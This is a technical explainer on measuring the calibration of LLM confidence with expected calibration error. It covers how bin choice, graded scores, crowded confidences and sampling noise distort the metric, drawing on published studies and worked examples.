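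Min-max scaling preserves the shape of the raw distribution. Here one group of very uncertain answers sets the bottom of the scale and pushes the other four groups towards the top. Amit and colleagues trim the extremes so that a few outliers can't do this. The rescaling option in LM-Polygraph's ECE code doesn't trim extreme values.

Only the binned mapping depends on the correctness scores. If the answers improved as in the earlier example, it would move all five groups into the top bin, while the other two columns would not change. Its ECE of 0 makes it look better calibrated than it is, because the mapping and the ECE are estimated from the same answers.

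Amit and colleagues used separate data for the two steps, and binned mapping still had the lowest ECE. However, it made confidence worse at ranking correct units above incorrect ones. A possible reason can be seen in the table, where the first three groups have different mean scores but get the same confidence, so their order is lost. Part of the difference between mappings may come from the raw measures, because the study paired each mapping with the raw measure that suited it best.

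Xinmeng Huang and colleagues found that binning improved a different metric, rank-calibration error. They recalibrated one uncertainty measure, semantic entropy, by replacing its values with bin averages. For GPT-3.5 on TriviaQA, scored with ROUGE-L, the error fell from 0.059 to 0.026. The two findings are compatible because binned averages can put whole groups in the right order, which lowers rank-calibration error, even though they create ties within groups, which lowers AUROC.

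### Bin coverage

An ECE figure doesn't show how many bins contain answers, so Lin and colleagues report bin coverage, the number of bins out of ten that the calibrated confidences occupy.

They calibrated with Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve from raw confidence to the probability of being correct. When raw confidence hardly differs between right and wrong answers, the fitted curve is nearly flat, and every answer gets a confidence close to the overall accuracy. Lin and colleagues call the extreme case, with a coverage of 1, "single bin collapse" and leave the ECE out of their tables when it occurs. It was common for confidence scores that average over all tokens. Using the probability of the least likely token instead usually gave much wider coverage, as these results for exact repairs of bugs show:

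| Model | Confidence score | ECE | Brier score | Bin coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama 70B | probability of the whole text, adjusted for length | 0.03 | 0.24 | 2 |
| CodeLlama 70B | lowest token probability | 0.04 | 0.20 | 8 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | probability of the whole text, adjusted for length | 0.02 | 0.21 | 2 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | lowest token probability | 0.05 | 0.18 | 8 |

For both models, the score with the lower ECE falls in only two bins and has the worse Brier score. CodeLlama 70B repaired 40.5% of the bugs exactly. Always predicting 0.405 would give a Brier score of 0.405 × 0.595, or 0.24, the same as that of the calibrated whole-text probability. So that probability was little more informative than the model's average accuracy, which can't be seen from its ECE of 0.03.

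Coverage is a crude count, though, because a bin with one answer counts as much as a bin with 500. It also depends on where the bin edges fall, so confidences of 0.89 and 0.91 cover two bins, while 0.81 and 0.89 cover only one despite being farther apart.

Coverage is also harder to interpret when scores pile up. Forecaster D, whose confidence always equals the score, covers only three bins on the original 1,000 answers because only three different scores occur. If all the scores were between 0.91 and 1.0, D would cover one bin, the same as a forecaster who always gave the average. Low coverage is a warning sign only if the scores vary more than the confidences do. Lin and colleagues avoid this by using binary correctness throughout. Even with their graded measure, the share of the necessary editing that a repair completes, they count a repair as correct whenever the share is above zero.

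### When the average score is high

Forecaster A always gives a confidence of 1.0, so its ECE is 1 − m, where m is the mean score. If m rose from 0.83 to 0.98, A's ECE would fall from 0.17 to 0.02, although its confidence would be no more informative than before.

This can reverse a comparison between forecasters. Suppose 900 answers score 1.0 and 100 score 0.8, which gives a mean of 0.98. Forecaster C still predicts 0.90 for the best answers and 0.75 for the others, so its ECE is 0.9 × 0.10 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.095. C had the lower ECE on the original answers, but A has the lower ECE now, even though C can identify all 100 imperfect answers and A can't identify any.

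A high mean score doesn't lower every forecaster's calibration error. If B's confidence stayed at 0.83, its ECE would rise from 0 to 0.15. Xinmeng Huang and colleagues describe the general case, in which confidence varies but is unrelated to correctness. The expected score is then m at every level of confidence, so the true calibration error is the average distance between confidence and m, which is small only if the confidences happen to lie near m.

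In *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency*, Wang, Khalid and colleagues (2026) warn that uniformly high confidence can produce a deceptively low ECE when accuracy is high. When they asked models to judge difficult factual claims and state their confidence, the models were consistently overconfident. The ECE ranged from 0.20 to 0.45 across three sets of claims for GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and two Gemini 2.5 models.

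For a model whose confidence is always close to 1, ECE is close to the share of wrong answers, so harder questions raise it even if the confidences stay the same. Question difficulty may therefore also explain part of a result from Müller and colleagues. They found a much higher ECE on multi-step mathematics and expert science questions than on factual recall, and concluded that token probabilities become unreliable when a task requires reasoning. They also caution that ECE mostly reflects accuracy when confidences fall in a narrow range, and they publish calibration plots with the number of answers in each bin so that readers can see when this happens.

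Amit and colleagues separated accuracy from confidence more directly by comparing ordinary models with versions that reason before answering. Reasoning raised the share of correct units by 78% and improved ECE by 61%, in relative terms, but it reduced AUROC by 23%, meaning that the models' confidence became worse at separating correct units from incorrect ones. In their statistical analysis, they attributed the better ECE to the higher accuracy and found no significant separate effect of reasoning.

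The relation between accuracy and ECE changed direction in that study, however. Higher accuracy went with lower ECE among the 34 models that got fewer than 60% of the units right, but with higher ECE among the 16 more accurate models, so a high average score doesn't guarantee a low ECE. This fits the example of B, whose ECE rises when its answers improve but its confidence doesn't. The paper calls the upper range an overconfidence regime, though, which suggests confidence that is too high rather than too low.

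### How much scores vary inside a bin

The scores also determine how precisely a bin's mean score can be measured. For a score S between 0 and 1, S² is never larger than S. If m is the mean score in a bin, it follows that

Var(S) = E[S²] − m² ≤ m − m² = m(1 − m)

The two sides are equal only if S² = S for every answer, which means that every score is 0 or 1. Binary scores therefore have the largest variance possible for a given mean, and graded scores usually have less. How much less depends on how low the poor scores go. Here are three bins, each with a mean score of 0.95:

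| Scores in the bin | Standard deviation | Standard error of the mean with 100 answers |
|---|---|---|
| 95% score 1, 5% score 0 | 0.22 | 0.022 |
| 90% score 1, 10% score 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.015 |
| 50% score 1, 50% score 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.005 |

The standard error is the typical distance between a sample's mean and the population mean. With independent answers, it equals the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of answers. The variance in the first bin, where scores are binary, is 19 times that in the last, where answers score 0.9 or 1.0, so the first bin would need 1,900 answers to match the precision of 100 in the last. A small number of answers may therefore be enough for tightly clustered ROUGE scores but far too few for binary ones. This matters because chance differences between mean confidence and mean score add to the measured ECE.

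If no score in the bin is below some value a, the limit is tighter. Since (1 − S)(S − a) can't be negative, its average can't be either, and rearranging that average gives

Var(S) ≤ (1 − m)(m − a)

With m = 0.95 and a = 0.9, the largest possible variance is 0.0025, which equals the variance of the last bin in the table. A high average alone does not guarantee a low variance, because a few complete failures can make a bin with a mean of 0.95 much noisier than a bin full of near-perfect answers.

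Converting graded scores to right or wrong can remove the advantage. In the last bin, where the answers are uniformly good, a threshold of 0.95 would count half of them as correct and half as incorrect, raising the standard deviation from 0.05 to 0.5.

### Sorting by the score instead of the confidence

An evaluator who sorts answers by their correctness scores gets a different quantity from ECE, and it can make a calibrated forecaster look badly wrong. Here a pile-up of scores really does fill a bin, since 600 of the 1,000 answers go into the group for a score of 1.0. Forecasters B and E both have an ECE of 0 on these answers, but sorting by score gives the following gaps:

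| Score | Answers | B's mean confidence | B's gap | E's mean confidence | E's gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 600 | 0.83 | 0.17 | 0.869 | 0.131 |
| 0.8 | 250 | 0.83 | 0.03 | 0.788 | 0.012 |
| 0.2 | 150 | 0.83 | 0.63 | 0.745 | 0.545 |
| weighted average | | | 0.204 | | 0.164 |

B appears to have an error of 0.204 and E an error of 0.164. Both look underconfident on the best answers and overconfident on the poor ones.

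The cause is selection on the outcome. A forecast of 0.5 for heads on a fair coin is perfectly calibrated, but if an evaluator looks only at the tosses that came up heads, the forecast was always 0.5 and the outcome was always 1. Similarly, the answers that scored 1.0 include many that turned out better than anyone could have predicted from the available information, and those that scored 0.2 include many that turned out worse. A forecaster who didn't know the scores in advance couldn't have adjusted their confidence for just those answers.

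Mean calibration requires E[S | C] = C, while sorting by score tests whether E[C | S] = S. A forecaster can meet both conditions only by matching every score. The first condition implies that the average of C × S equals the average of C², and the second implies that it equals the average of S². The average of (C − S)², or C² − 2CS + S², must then be 0. Sorting by score therefore makes a mean-calibrated forecaster look miscalibrated unless it predicts every score exactly.

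Grouping answers by outcome is valid for measuring how well confidence separates correct answers from incorrect ones, which doesn't require confidence to match the average score in either group. Lin and colleagues compare the confidences of correct and incorrect repairs this way. For most models on the bug-repair set, the distance between the two distributions was 0.01 to 0.03 when confidence was averaged over all tokens, but at least 0.13 when it was the lowest token probability.

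### Where published scores pile up

Published histograms of ROUGE-L scores seem to be rare. Xinmeng Huang and colleagues show two for GPT-3.5. On TriviaQA, which has short factual answers, the scores cluster near both 0 and 1. On Meadow, a more open-ended question set, they are less concentrated at the two ends. Neither histogram shows scores piling up only near 1.

The accuracy figures that Kuhn and colleagues gave for the OPT models allow a rough check, if an exact match counts as a ROUGE-L score of 1:

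| ROUGE-L score | TriviaQA | CoQA |
|---|---|---|
| exact match | 39.4% | 64.6% |
| above 0.5, not an exact match | 6.2% | 12.0% |
| above 0.3, up to 0.5 | 5.0% | 5.8% |
| 0.3 or less | 49.4% | 17.6% |

On TriviaQA, nearly nine in ten answers either match exactly or score 0.3 or less. These scores are close to binary, so their variance is probably not far below m(1 − m).

CoQA, where the model answers questions about a given passage, comes much closer to the pattern of the invented 1,000 answers. Almost two-thirds of the scores are at the maximum, with a smaller group at the bottom. The percentages imply a mean score between 0.72 and 0.85. A forecaster who always said 1.0 would therefore have an ECE of 0.15 to 0.28, so the mean score on CoQA was still too low for indiscriminate confidence to produce a low ECE.

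ROUGE-L scores near 1 are less likely for summaries. When a summary and its reference have the same length, a score of 0.9 requires 90% of the words to match in the same order, and two people summarizing the same article would seldom agree that closely. High scores are more plausible when the task leaves little choice of wording, such as copying an answer from a passage or writing text that follows a fixed template.

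## How crowded and sparse bins change the measured error

When most answers fall in one bin, errors in opposite directions can cancel within it, making ECE too low. The remaining answers may be scattered thinly over other bins, where chance differences between confidence and score add to ECE and can make it too high. The size of both effects depends on where the bin edges lie. *ConfidenceBench* (2026), a test of how well LLMs judge their own answers, uses ten equal-width bins and notes that its results are sensitive to this choice.

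### Errors that cancel inside a bin

Suppose 500 answers have a confidence of 0.91 and a mean score of 0.94, while another 500 have a confidence of 0.99 and a mean score of 0.96. The forecaster is underconfident about the first group and overconfident about the second, by 0.03 in each case. With ten equal-width bins, all 1,000 answers fall between 0.9 and 1.0, where mean confidence and mean score are both 0.95. The ECE is 0, although the true calibration error is 0.03.

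With fifteen bins, an edge at 0.933 separates the two groups and the ECE is 0.03. But more bins don't always help. If one group had a confidence of 0.89 and a mean score of 0.92, and the other had a confidence of 0.92 and a mean score of 0.89, ten bins would separate them and give an ECE of 0.03, while fifteen would put both in the bin from 0.867 to 0.933 and give 0.

The first example requires only a forecaster who exaggerates small differences between good answers. Confidence rises by 0.08 from one group to the other, but the mean score rises by only 0.02. Confidence is then too low at the bottom of the crowded region and too high at the top, and a bin that covers the whole region averages the two errors.

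With unlimited data, binning can never make the error look larger than it is. To see why, write r(c) for the signed gap at confidence c:

r(c) = E[S | C = c] − c

The true calibration error is the average of |r(C)| over all answers. Inside bin b, the mean score minus the mean confidence is the average of r(C) over the answers in that bin. ECE takes the absolute value after this averaging, while the true calibration error takes it before. Jensen's inequality states that a convex function of an average is never larger than the average of the function. The absolute value is convex, so

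| E[r(C) | C in b] | ≤ E[ |r(C)| | C in b ]

Multiplying both sides by the bin's share of the answers and summing over the bins gives the binned error on the left and the true calibration error on the right. The two are equal only if r never changes sign within a bin. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (Kumar, Liang and Ma, 2019) proves the result for binary correctness, and *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) gives the short version used here. No step requires S to be 0 or 1, so the result also holds for graded scores.

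The cancelled error can be large. In an example from *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels*, a forecaster gives confidences of 0.25 and 0.75 equally often, but every outcome is a fair coin toss. The true calibration error is 0.25, and the error measured with a single bin is 0. Kumar and colleagues show that for any set of bins, there is a case where the binned error is 0 and the true error is at least 0.49.

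Near the top of the scale, however, overconfidence and underconfidence can cancel less. Suppose a bin's mean confidence and mean score are both m, so the gap is 0. No score exceeds 1, so the mean score of answers with confidence c can exceed c by at most 1 − c. Underconfidence therefore averages at most 1 − m over the whole bin. Because the gap is 0, overconfidence averages the same amount as underconfidence, so the true error is at most 2(1 − m), or 0.10 when m is 0.95.

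An error close to this limit is possible if a few answers fail completely. Suppose 950 answers have a confidence of 0.95 and all score 1, while 50 have a confidence of 0.96 and all score 0. The forecaster is then most confident about the answers that are wrong. With ten bins, all the answers fall in the same bin, where mean confidence is 0.9505 and the mean score is 0.95, so the ECE is 0.0005. The true calibration error is 0.0955.

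The same inequality applies to the averages in a finite test set, so splitting a bin into smaller ones cannot lower the ECE calculated from the same answers. Going from ten equal-width bins to twenty cuts every bin in half, so ECE rises or stays the same. ECE can change in either direction, as in the examples above, when going from ten bins to fifteen moves the edges.

Kumar and colleagues looked for cancelled error in an image classifier that was right on 64.3% of images. They recalibrated its confidence with Platt scaling, chose equal-mass bins on separate data, and measured the error on 25,000 further images. The error appeared to be about 0.02 with 15 bins and at least twice that with more bins. They used a version of ECE based on squared gaps and reported similar findings for ordinary ECE. Sampling noise also grows with the number of bins, so a rise like this is evidence of cancelled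 error only if noise can't account for it.

### Large errors on few answers

ECE can also be low because the badly calibrated answers are rare. Suppose 980 of 1,000 answers have a confidence of 0.96 and a mean score of 0.96, while the other 20 have a confidence of 0.75 and a mean score of 0.35. The gap of 0.40 on 2% of the answers adds only 0.02 × 0.40 = 0.008 to ECE. A forecaster whose confidence is 0.01 too high on every answer has a higher ECE of 0.01.

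The true calibration error is also 0.008, so binning isn't the cause here. Posocco and Bonnefoy (2021), in *Estimating Expected Calibration Errors*, point out that ECE weights each part of the confidence scale by how many answers fall there. When most answers are good, the poor ones that a user most wants to catch may be too few to affect the average much.

Two common measures give such a group more influence. One squares the gaps before averaging and takes the square root at the end. The forecaster with the bad 2% then has an error of √(0.02 × 0.40²) = 0.057, compared with 0.01 for the forecaster who is slightly wrong everywhere. The other is the maximum calibration error, the largest gap in any bin, which is 0.40 for the forecaster with the bad 2%.

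The maximum gap across bins is a poor measure when bins are sparse. A bin that holds one right-or-wrong answer with a confidence of 0.5 always has a gap of 0.5, even if the forecaster is perfectly calibrated. With 20 right-or-wrong answers and a true mean of 0.35, the standard error is still 0.11, which is small enough to distinguish a gap of 0.40 from 0 but not from 0.30.

### How chance differences add to ECE

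A calibrated forecaster who gives ten answers a confidence of 0.9 should expect nine of them to be right. If either eight or all ten are right, the bin has a gap of 0.1. ECE ignores the direction of the gap, so chance differences in separate bins add up instead of cancelling. *V-ECE* (2026), which proposes a different estimator, notes that this makes ECE positive even for a perfectly calibrated model.

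The amount of noise is easiest to derive for squared ECE, the average of the squared gaps weighted by bin occupancy. Let D = S − C be an answer's score minus its confidence, with mean μ_b and variance σ_b² within bin b.

1. The gap in the bin is the average of n_b independent values of D. Its expected square is μ_b² + σ_b²/n_b.
2. ECE weights the bin by n_b/n. The weighted term is (n_b/n) μ_b² + σ_b²/n.
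3. Adding the bins, and allowing for some of them to be empty, gives

E[squared ECE] = Σ_b p_b μ_b² + (1/n) Σ_b σ_b² (1 − (1 − p_b)ⁿ)

Here p_b is the probability that an answer falls in bin b, and the last factor is the probability that the bin is not empty. The first sum is the value unlimited data would give, and the second is noise. Chatterjee and Barber (2026) derive this formula for binary correctness in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, but the same steps also work for graded scores. The formula assumes fixed bin edges, so it is only approximate for equal-mass bins whose edges are set using the same answers.

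In step 2, n_b drops out of the noise term. A bin with five answers has a much noisier gap than a bin with 500, but its weight is smaller by the same factor. Each occupied bin therefore adds σ_b²/n, however many answers it holds. For a calibrated forecaster, the first sum is 0, so squared ECE is on average the sum of σ_b² over the occupied bins, divided by n.

The table applies this to 200 answers from a calibrated forecaster. The noise column gives the square root of the expected squared ECE, so it is on the same scale as confidence. The last column shows how many answers would reduce the noise to 0.01.

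| Confidences and scores | Bins | Occupied | Average variance in a bin | Noise with 200 answers | Answers needed for 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| spread evenly from 0 to 1, binary | 15 equal-width | 15 | 0.167 | 0.11 | 25,000 |
| close to 0.97, binary | 15 equal-mass | 15 | 0.029 | 0.05 | about 4,400 |
| close to 0.97, binary | 15 equal-width | 1 | 0.029 | 0.01 | about 290 |
| close to 0.97, graded, standard deviation 0.05 | 15 equal-mass | 15 | 0.0025 | 0.01 | 375 |

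An error of 0.11 is large enough to make a perfectly calibrated forecaster look badly calibrated. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (Roelofs, Cain and colleagues, 2022) also reports large errors in simulations of a calibrated classifier with 200 examples and fifteen bins. Crowding the scores near 0.97 lowers the noise because binary outcomes vary less when nearly all of them are 1. Even so, the error of 0.05 in the second row is larger than the scores' average distance from 1, which is 0.03.

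The third row has the least noise among the binary cases because all the answers share a single bin, but real errors can also cancel within that bin. In the last row, the graded scores are tightly clustered, so fifteen bins have about as little noise as one bin of binary scores.

Ordinary ECE uses absolute gaps, and for these occupancy does matter. The average absolute size of a normally distributed error is √(2/π), or about 0.8, times its standard deviation. For a calibrated forecaster, a bin's gap has a standard deviation of σ_b/√n_b. Weighting each bin by n_b/n then gives an expected ECE of roughly

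(0.8/n) Σ_b σ_b √n_b

The normal approximation is rough for bins with only a few answers. The next table compares the two versions for 1,000 answers. It uses a standard deviation of 0.3 in every bin, which is the value for binary scores with a mean of 0.9.

| Answers per bin | Noise in ordinary ECE | Noise in squared ECE, after taking the root |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 in one bin | 0.008 | 0.009 |
| 910 in one bin, 10 in each of nine others | 0.014 | 0.030 |
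| 100 in each of ten bins | 0.024 | 0.030 |

If answers have the same variance in every bin, spreading them evenly over ten bins produces √10 (about 3.2) times as much noise in ordinary ECE as putting them all in one bin. When one bin holds 91% of the answers and the other nine share the remaining 9%, the noise falls between these two levels, and the nine sparse bins produce almost half of it.

*Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026), a study of how training LLMs to agree with users affects their confidence, warns that sparse equal-width bins make ECE estimates highly variable and comparisons between models misleading. The gaps in sparse bins are unreliable, but sparse bins do not necessarily inflate ordinary ECE more than evenly filled ones. In the table, the evenly filled bins inflate it most.

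With binary correctness, the variances are usually far from equal. A calibrated forecaster's outcomes at confidence c have a variance of c(1 − c), which is 0.25 at a confidence of 0.5 but only 0.0475 at 0.95. Suppose the ten bins in the middle row of the table have confidences of 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95. The root of the expected squared ECE is then 0.041, and the nine sparse bins account for 97% of the noise. If all 1,000 answers had a confidence of 0.95, the root would be 0.007. A few answers at low confidence can greatly increase a calibrated forecaster's measured error.

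### Why a pile-up can push ECE either way

One forecaster can have an ECE that is too low with one set of bins and too high with another. Suppose confidence is spread evenly between 0.9 and 1.0, and the mean score rises a quarter as fast as confidence:

E[S | C = c] = 0.95 + 0.25 × (c − 0.95)

The forecaster is underconfident below 0.95 and overconfident above it. The true calibration error is 0.019 with absolute gaps and 0.022 with squared gaps. The table uses squared gaps because the formula above applies to them directly. It again shows the square root of the expected value. The graded scores have a standard deviation of 0.05 at each level of confidence.

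| Equal-width bins from 0 to 1 | Occupied bins | Unlimited data | 1,000 binary scores | 1,000 graded scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0 | 0.007 | 0.002 |
| 20 | 2 | 0.019 | 0.021 | 0.019 |
| 50 | 5 | 0.021 | 0.026 | 0.022 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.022 | 0.031 | 0.022 |
| 200 | 20 | 0.022 | 0.038 | 0.023 |

With ten bins, the over- and underconfidence cancel, and the 0.007 measured with binary scores is entirely noise. With 200 bins, they barely cancel, but noise raises the binary figure to 0.038, about 75% above the true value. Twenty bins give a figure close to the true value, partly by luck, because the bin edge at 0.95 is exactly where the forecaster changes from underconfident to overconfident.

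When graded scores vary this little, an evaluation can use far more bins before sampling noise substantially inflates the measured error. The usual ten bins are then too few, because the main risk is that overconfidence and underconfidence cancel within a bin. A few complete failures would increase the variance enough that the extra bins would no longer be safe to use.

*Why Constants Matter in Distribution Testing* (Kipnis, 2026) describes the same trade-off for forecasts that give a full probability distribution for a number, such as tomorrow's temperature. If such forecasts are calibrated, outcomes fall evenly across the percentiles of the forecast distributions. In the paper's example, the density of outcomes instead rises and falls 50 times between the lowest percentile and the highest. The true error, measured as the area between this density and a flat one, is 0.127.

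Ten bins would miss this error completely, since each would cover exactly five rises and falls. For a test set of 5,000 outcomes, Kipnis calculates that up to 303 bins are acceptable if the chances of a false alarm and a missed error can total as much as 0.1. More bins would reduce cancellation further, but the test would become less reliable because each bin would hold too few outcomes. The calculation is for a test of miscalibration, so 303 isn't a recommended number of bins for calculating the ECE of LLM answers.

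Chatterjee and Barber compared several rules for choosing the number of bins in simulations with binary outcomes and evenly spread confidences. With ten bins, the measured error underestimated the true error by more as the relation between confidence and correctness became more irregular. With one bin per 20 answers, it stayed too high even as the test set grew. This follows from the noise formula, because the number of bins grows in proportion to n, so the noise term never shrinks. For evenly spread confidences and binary outcomes, the term stays at about 0.167/20, or 0.09 after taking the square root.

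They found a similar pattern for four classifiers that judge whether an Amazon review is positive or negative, using samples of 100 to 10,000 reviews. One bin per 20 reviews again gave persistently high estimates. Ten bins worked well for two of the classifiers but gave inconsistent results for the other two. The reference value in this experiment was also a binned estimate, but it used 50,000 reviews and was corrected for noise.

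*Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error* (Futami and Fujisawa, 2024) derives upper limits on the bias of ECE for equal-width and equal-mass bins, and uses them to find the number of bins that minimizes the limit. According to Chatterjee and Barber, this number grows with the cube root of the sample size, so doubling the number of bins requires eight times as many answers. But a rule based only on sample size doesn't account for where confidence scores cluster. In the example above, most bins would lie below 0.9, where there are no answers.

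No estimation method can avoid the problem for every forecaster. If every answer has a different confidence, a test set contains only one outcome at each level, so a calibrated forecaster can look the same as one whose errors alternate between neighbouring confidences. Chatterjee and Barber, adapting an earlier proof, show that for binary correctness and confidences around c, any estimate of the squared error has a worst-case bias of at least c(1 − c)/2 at any sample size. This is 0.125 at a confidence of 0.5 and 0.024 at 0.95. Estimates are reliable only if we assume something about the forecaster, for example that expected scores change gradually with confidence.

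### Crowded confidence in six LLMs

Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, measured how strongly LLMs' stated confidence crowds around a few values, and how much the choice of bins then matters. They asked six main models for an answer and a whole-number confidence, usually from 0 to 100, which they rescaled to between 0 and 1. The questions were 1,000 multiple-choice knowledge questions from MMLU, 1,319 school mathematics problems from GSM8K, and 817 questions from TruthfulQA that invite common misconceptions. Every answer was either right or wrong, so the study provides evidence about crowded confidence but not about graded correctness scores.

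On the 0–100 scale, the three most common values covered 78.2% to 92.1% of each model's responses. The table gives averages over the three question sets.

| Model | Most common confidence | Share of responses | Share of top three values | Different values used | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 95 | 42.1% | 85.3% | 21 | 0.81 | 0.08 |
| LLaMA-4-Maverick | 90 | 35.6% | 78.2% | 28 | 0.76 | 0.11 |
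| LLaMA-4-Scout | 90 | 38.9% | 81.5% | 24 | 0.72 | 0.13 |
| Qwen3-235B | 95 | 51.2% | 88.6% | 19 | 0.79 | 0.13 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 | 68.4% | 92.1% | 17 | 0.78 | 0.15 |
| Qwen3-30B | 100 | 55.8% | 90.3% | 15 | 0.68 | 0.17 |

High accuracy doesn't explain the crowding. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 79% of the time when it gave a confidence of 100, compared with 78% overall. Dai and Wang attribute the crowding partly to a preference for round numbers. GPT-5.2 chose a multiple of five in 94.2% of cases on the usual scale, and still in 76.8% when asked for a number from 0 to 73.

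Changing the limits of the scale didn't spread out the models' confidence scores. When the lowest permitted value was 60, the models still gave numbers near the top, and the central 90% of Qwen3-30B's responses covered only 3.1% of the range. GPT-5.2's ECE rose from 0.08 to 0.16. Sampling the models' output more randomly made round numbers only slightly less common. On MMLU, at the highest randomness tested, GPT-5.2 still gave a multiple of five 88.1% of the time.

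Dai and Wang recalculated ECE for two models on MMLU to see how much it depends on the bins. Within each row, the answers and confidences stay the same.

| Model and scale | 10 equal-width bins | 15 equal-width bins | 20 equal-width bins | 10 equal-mass bins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, 0–100 | 0.082 | 0.095 | 0.102 | 0.051 |
| GPT-5.2, 0–20 | 0.051 | 0.054 | 0.058 | 0.048 |
| LLaMA-4-Maverick, 0–100 | 0.115 | 0.132 | 0.145 | 0.078 |
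| LLaMA-4-Maverick, 0–20 | 0.082 | 0.085 | 0.089 | 0.075 |

On the 0–100 scale, going from ten to twenty equal-width bins raised GPT-5.2's ECE by 24% and LLaMA-4-Maverick's by 26%. The inequality for split bins predicts an increase. The paper's text gives a change of about 13% for GPT-5.2, which doesn't match its table.

Two of the most common confidences, 95 and 100, share a bin when there are ten bins that include their upper edge, but not when there are twenty. If bins include their lower edge instead, a confidence of 90 also falls in the top bin of ten. LLaMA-4-Maverick gave exactly 90 on 33.9% of the MMLU questions, so the software's edge rule determines which bin holds about a third of its answers.

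Changing from equal-width to equal-mass bins lowered ECE by 0.031 for GPT-5.2 and by 0.037 for LLaMA-4-Maverick. Dai and Wang call such differences purely an artifact of binning, since the responses are identical. If every bin were overconfident, ECE would equal mean confidence minus accuracy, however the bins were drawn. Since ECE fell, some equal-width bins must have been overconfident and others underconfident, and the equal-mass bins pooled some of these opposing errors.

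The lower figure isn't necessarily closer to the truth. Real errors may have cancelled in the equal-mass bins, or chance differences may have raised the equal-width figure. By the approximation above, a calibrated model with 85% accuracy, 1,000 answers and ten evenly filled bins would have an ECE of about 0.03 from noise alone. The differences between the columns are of a similar size, so these figures can't show which explanation is right.

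The ranking of the scales was more stable than the ECE values. For both models, the 0–20 scale had the lowest ECE with ten, fifteen and twenty equal-width bins, followed by 0–50 and then 0–100. Dai and Wang conclude that their finding in favour of the 0–20 scale doesn't depend on the number of bins. But the size of the advantage depends heavily on the type of bin. The 0–20 scale lowered ECE by about 0.03 for each model with ten equal-width bins, but by only 0.003 with ten equal-mass bins, a difference that chance could easily produce with 1,000 questions.

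The paper supports the 0–20 scale mainly with another measure, metacognitive efficiency, which compares how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones with how well the model performs the task. A value of 1 means that confidence uses all the available information. On MMLU, efficiency rose from 0.94 to 0.97 for GPT-5.2 and from 0.84 to 0.91 for LLaMA-4-Maverick when the scale changed from 0–100 to 0–20. This measure needs a cut-off between high and low confidence but no bins, so the evidence that a 0–20 scale makes confidence more informative is stronger than the evidence that it improves calibration.

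## Adaptive bins and smoothed calibration measures

Errors can cancel inside a crowded bin when there are only a few bins, while noise inflates the measured calibration error when there are many. Researchers have tried to address these problems by moving the bin edges to where answers are concentrated, subtracting the expected noise, or replacing bins with smooth weights or a running total. They designed almost all of these methods for binary correctness.

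Results about unlimited data that hold for binary correctness also hold for graded scores, if the calibration measure depends only on the confidences and the average score at each confidence. Suppose each score S is replaced with a coin toss that gives 1 with probability S and 0 otherwise. The scores become binary but their average at each confidence stays the same, so with unlimited data the measure keeps the same value. The noise in a finite sample does change, because coin tosses vary more than the scores they replace.

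### Equal-mass bins

Nguyen and O'Connor (2015), in *Posterior calibration and exploratory analysis for natural language processing models*, gave an early algorithm for equal-mass bins. They studied programs that label words as nouns, verbs and so on. Most of the programs' confidences were close to 0 or 1, which left the middle equal-width bins with few words and unreliable averages. Their algorithm takes a target bin size β instead of a bin width:

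1. Sort the answers by confidence.
2. Put the first β answers in the first bin, the next β in the second, and so on.
3. If the last bin has fewer than β answers, merge it with the one before.
4. Calculate the mean confidence and the mean score in each bin.
5. Average the squared gaps, weighted by bin occupancy, and take the square root.

Using absolute gaps in step 5 gives ordinary ECE. The steps work unchanged for graded scores, and the algorithm's main guarantee still holds. The standard error of a bin's mean score is at most 0.5/√β, because the standard deviation of a score between 0 and 1 is never more than 0.5. This limit is 0.035 for bins of 200 answers and 0.007 for bins of 5,000, the size Nguyen and O'Connor used in their main experiments. They call the choice of β a major unsolved issue.

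Equal-mass bins are narrow where confidences are crowded and wide where they are sparse. Suppose 900 of 1,000 answers have confidences spread evenly from 0.9 to 1.0, and the other 100 have lower confidences. Of ten equal-mass bins, nine cover the crowded region, each about 0.011 wide, and one covers everything below 0.9. If 50 answers in that wide bin have a confidence of 0.2 and a mean score of 0.5, and the other 50 have a confidence of 0.7 and a mean score of 0.4, their opposite errors of 0.3 cancel, which makes the measured error 0.03 too low. Equal-width bins would separate the two groups. When most answers are good, many of the poor ones are likely to fall in the wide bin.

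### Subtracting the expected noise

Another approach keeps the bins but corrects the result. As derived earlier, noise adds the variance of S − C divided by the number of answers to a bin's expected squared gap. The debiased estimator, which Roelofs and colleagues credit to two 2012 papers on forecast evaluation, estimates this amount from the data and subtracts it:

debiased squared error = Σ_b (n_b / n) × (gap_b² − s_b² / n_b)

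Here s_b² is the sample variance of S − C in bin b. This version is the right one for graded scores, because software that estimates the variance from the fraction correct, as p(1 − p), would subtract too much.

For example, a bin might hold 100 answers, all with a confidence of 0.95, and have a mean score of 0.91. The raw gap is 0.04. If the scores are binary, the correction lowers it to 0.028. If they are graded and have a standard deviation of 0.05, the corrected gap is still 0.040 to three decimal places, because there was hardly any noise to remove.

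The user still has to choose the number of bins, and each bin needs at least two answers to estimate its variance. The corrected total can be negative, which means the gaps are no larger than noise would produce. The estimator doesn't correct for errors that cancel inside a bin, so it is most useful with many narrow bins, where cancellation is small and noise is large.

### The monotonic sweep

Roelofs and colleagues proposed a way to let the data choose the number of bins. Their method, the monotonic sweep, assumes that answers with higher confidence are right at least as often as answers with lower confidence:

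1. Start with one bin, then sort the answers into two equal-mass bins.
2. Check that the mean score never falls from one bin to the next.
3. If it doesn't fall, add a bin and check again.
4. When it does fall, go back to the last number of bins that passed and calculate the calibration error with those.

The idea is that bins that are too small have noisy averages, which soon get out of order. The sweep does not require choosing a number of bins, and it needs only bin averages, so it also works on graded scores.

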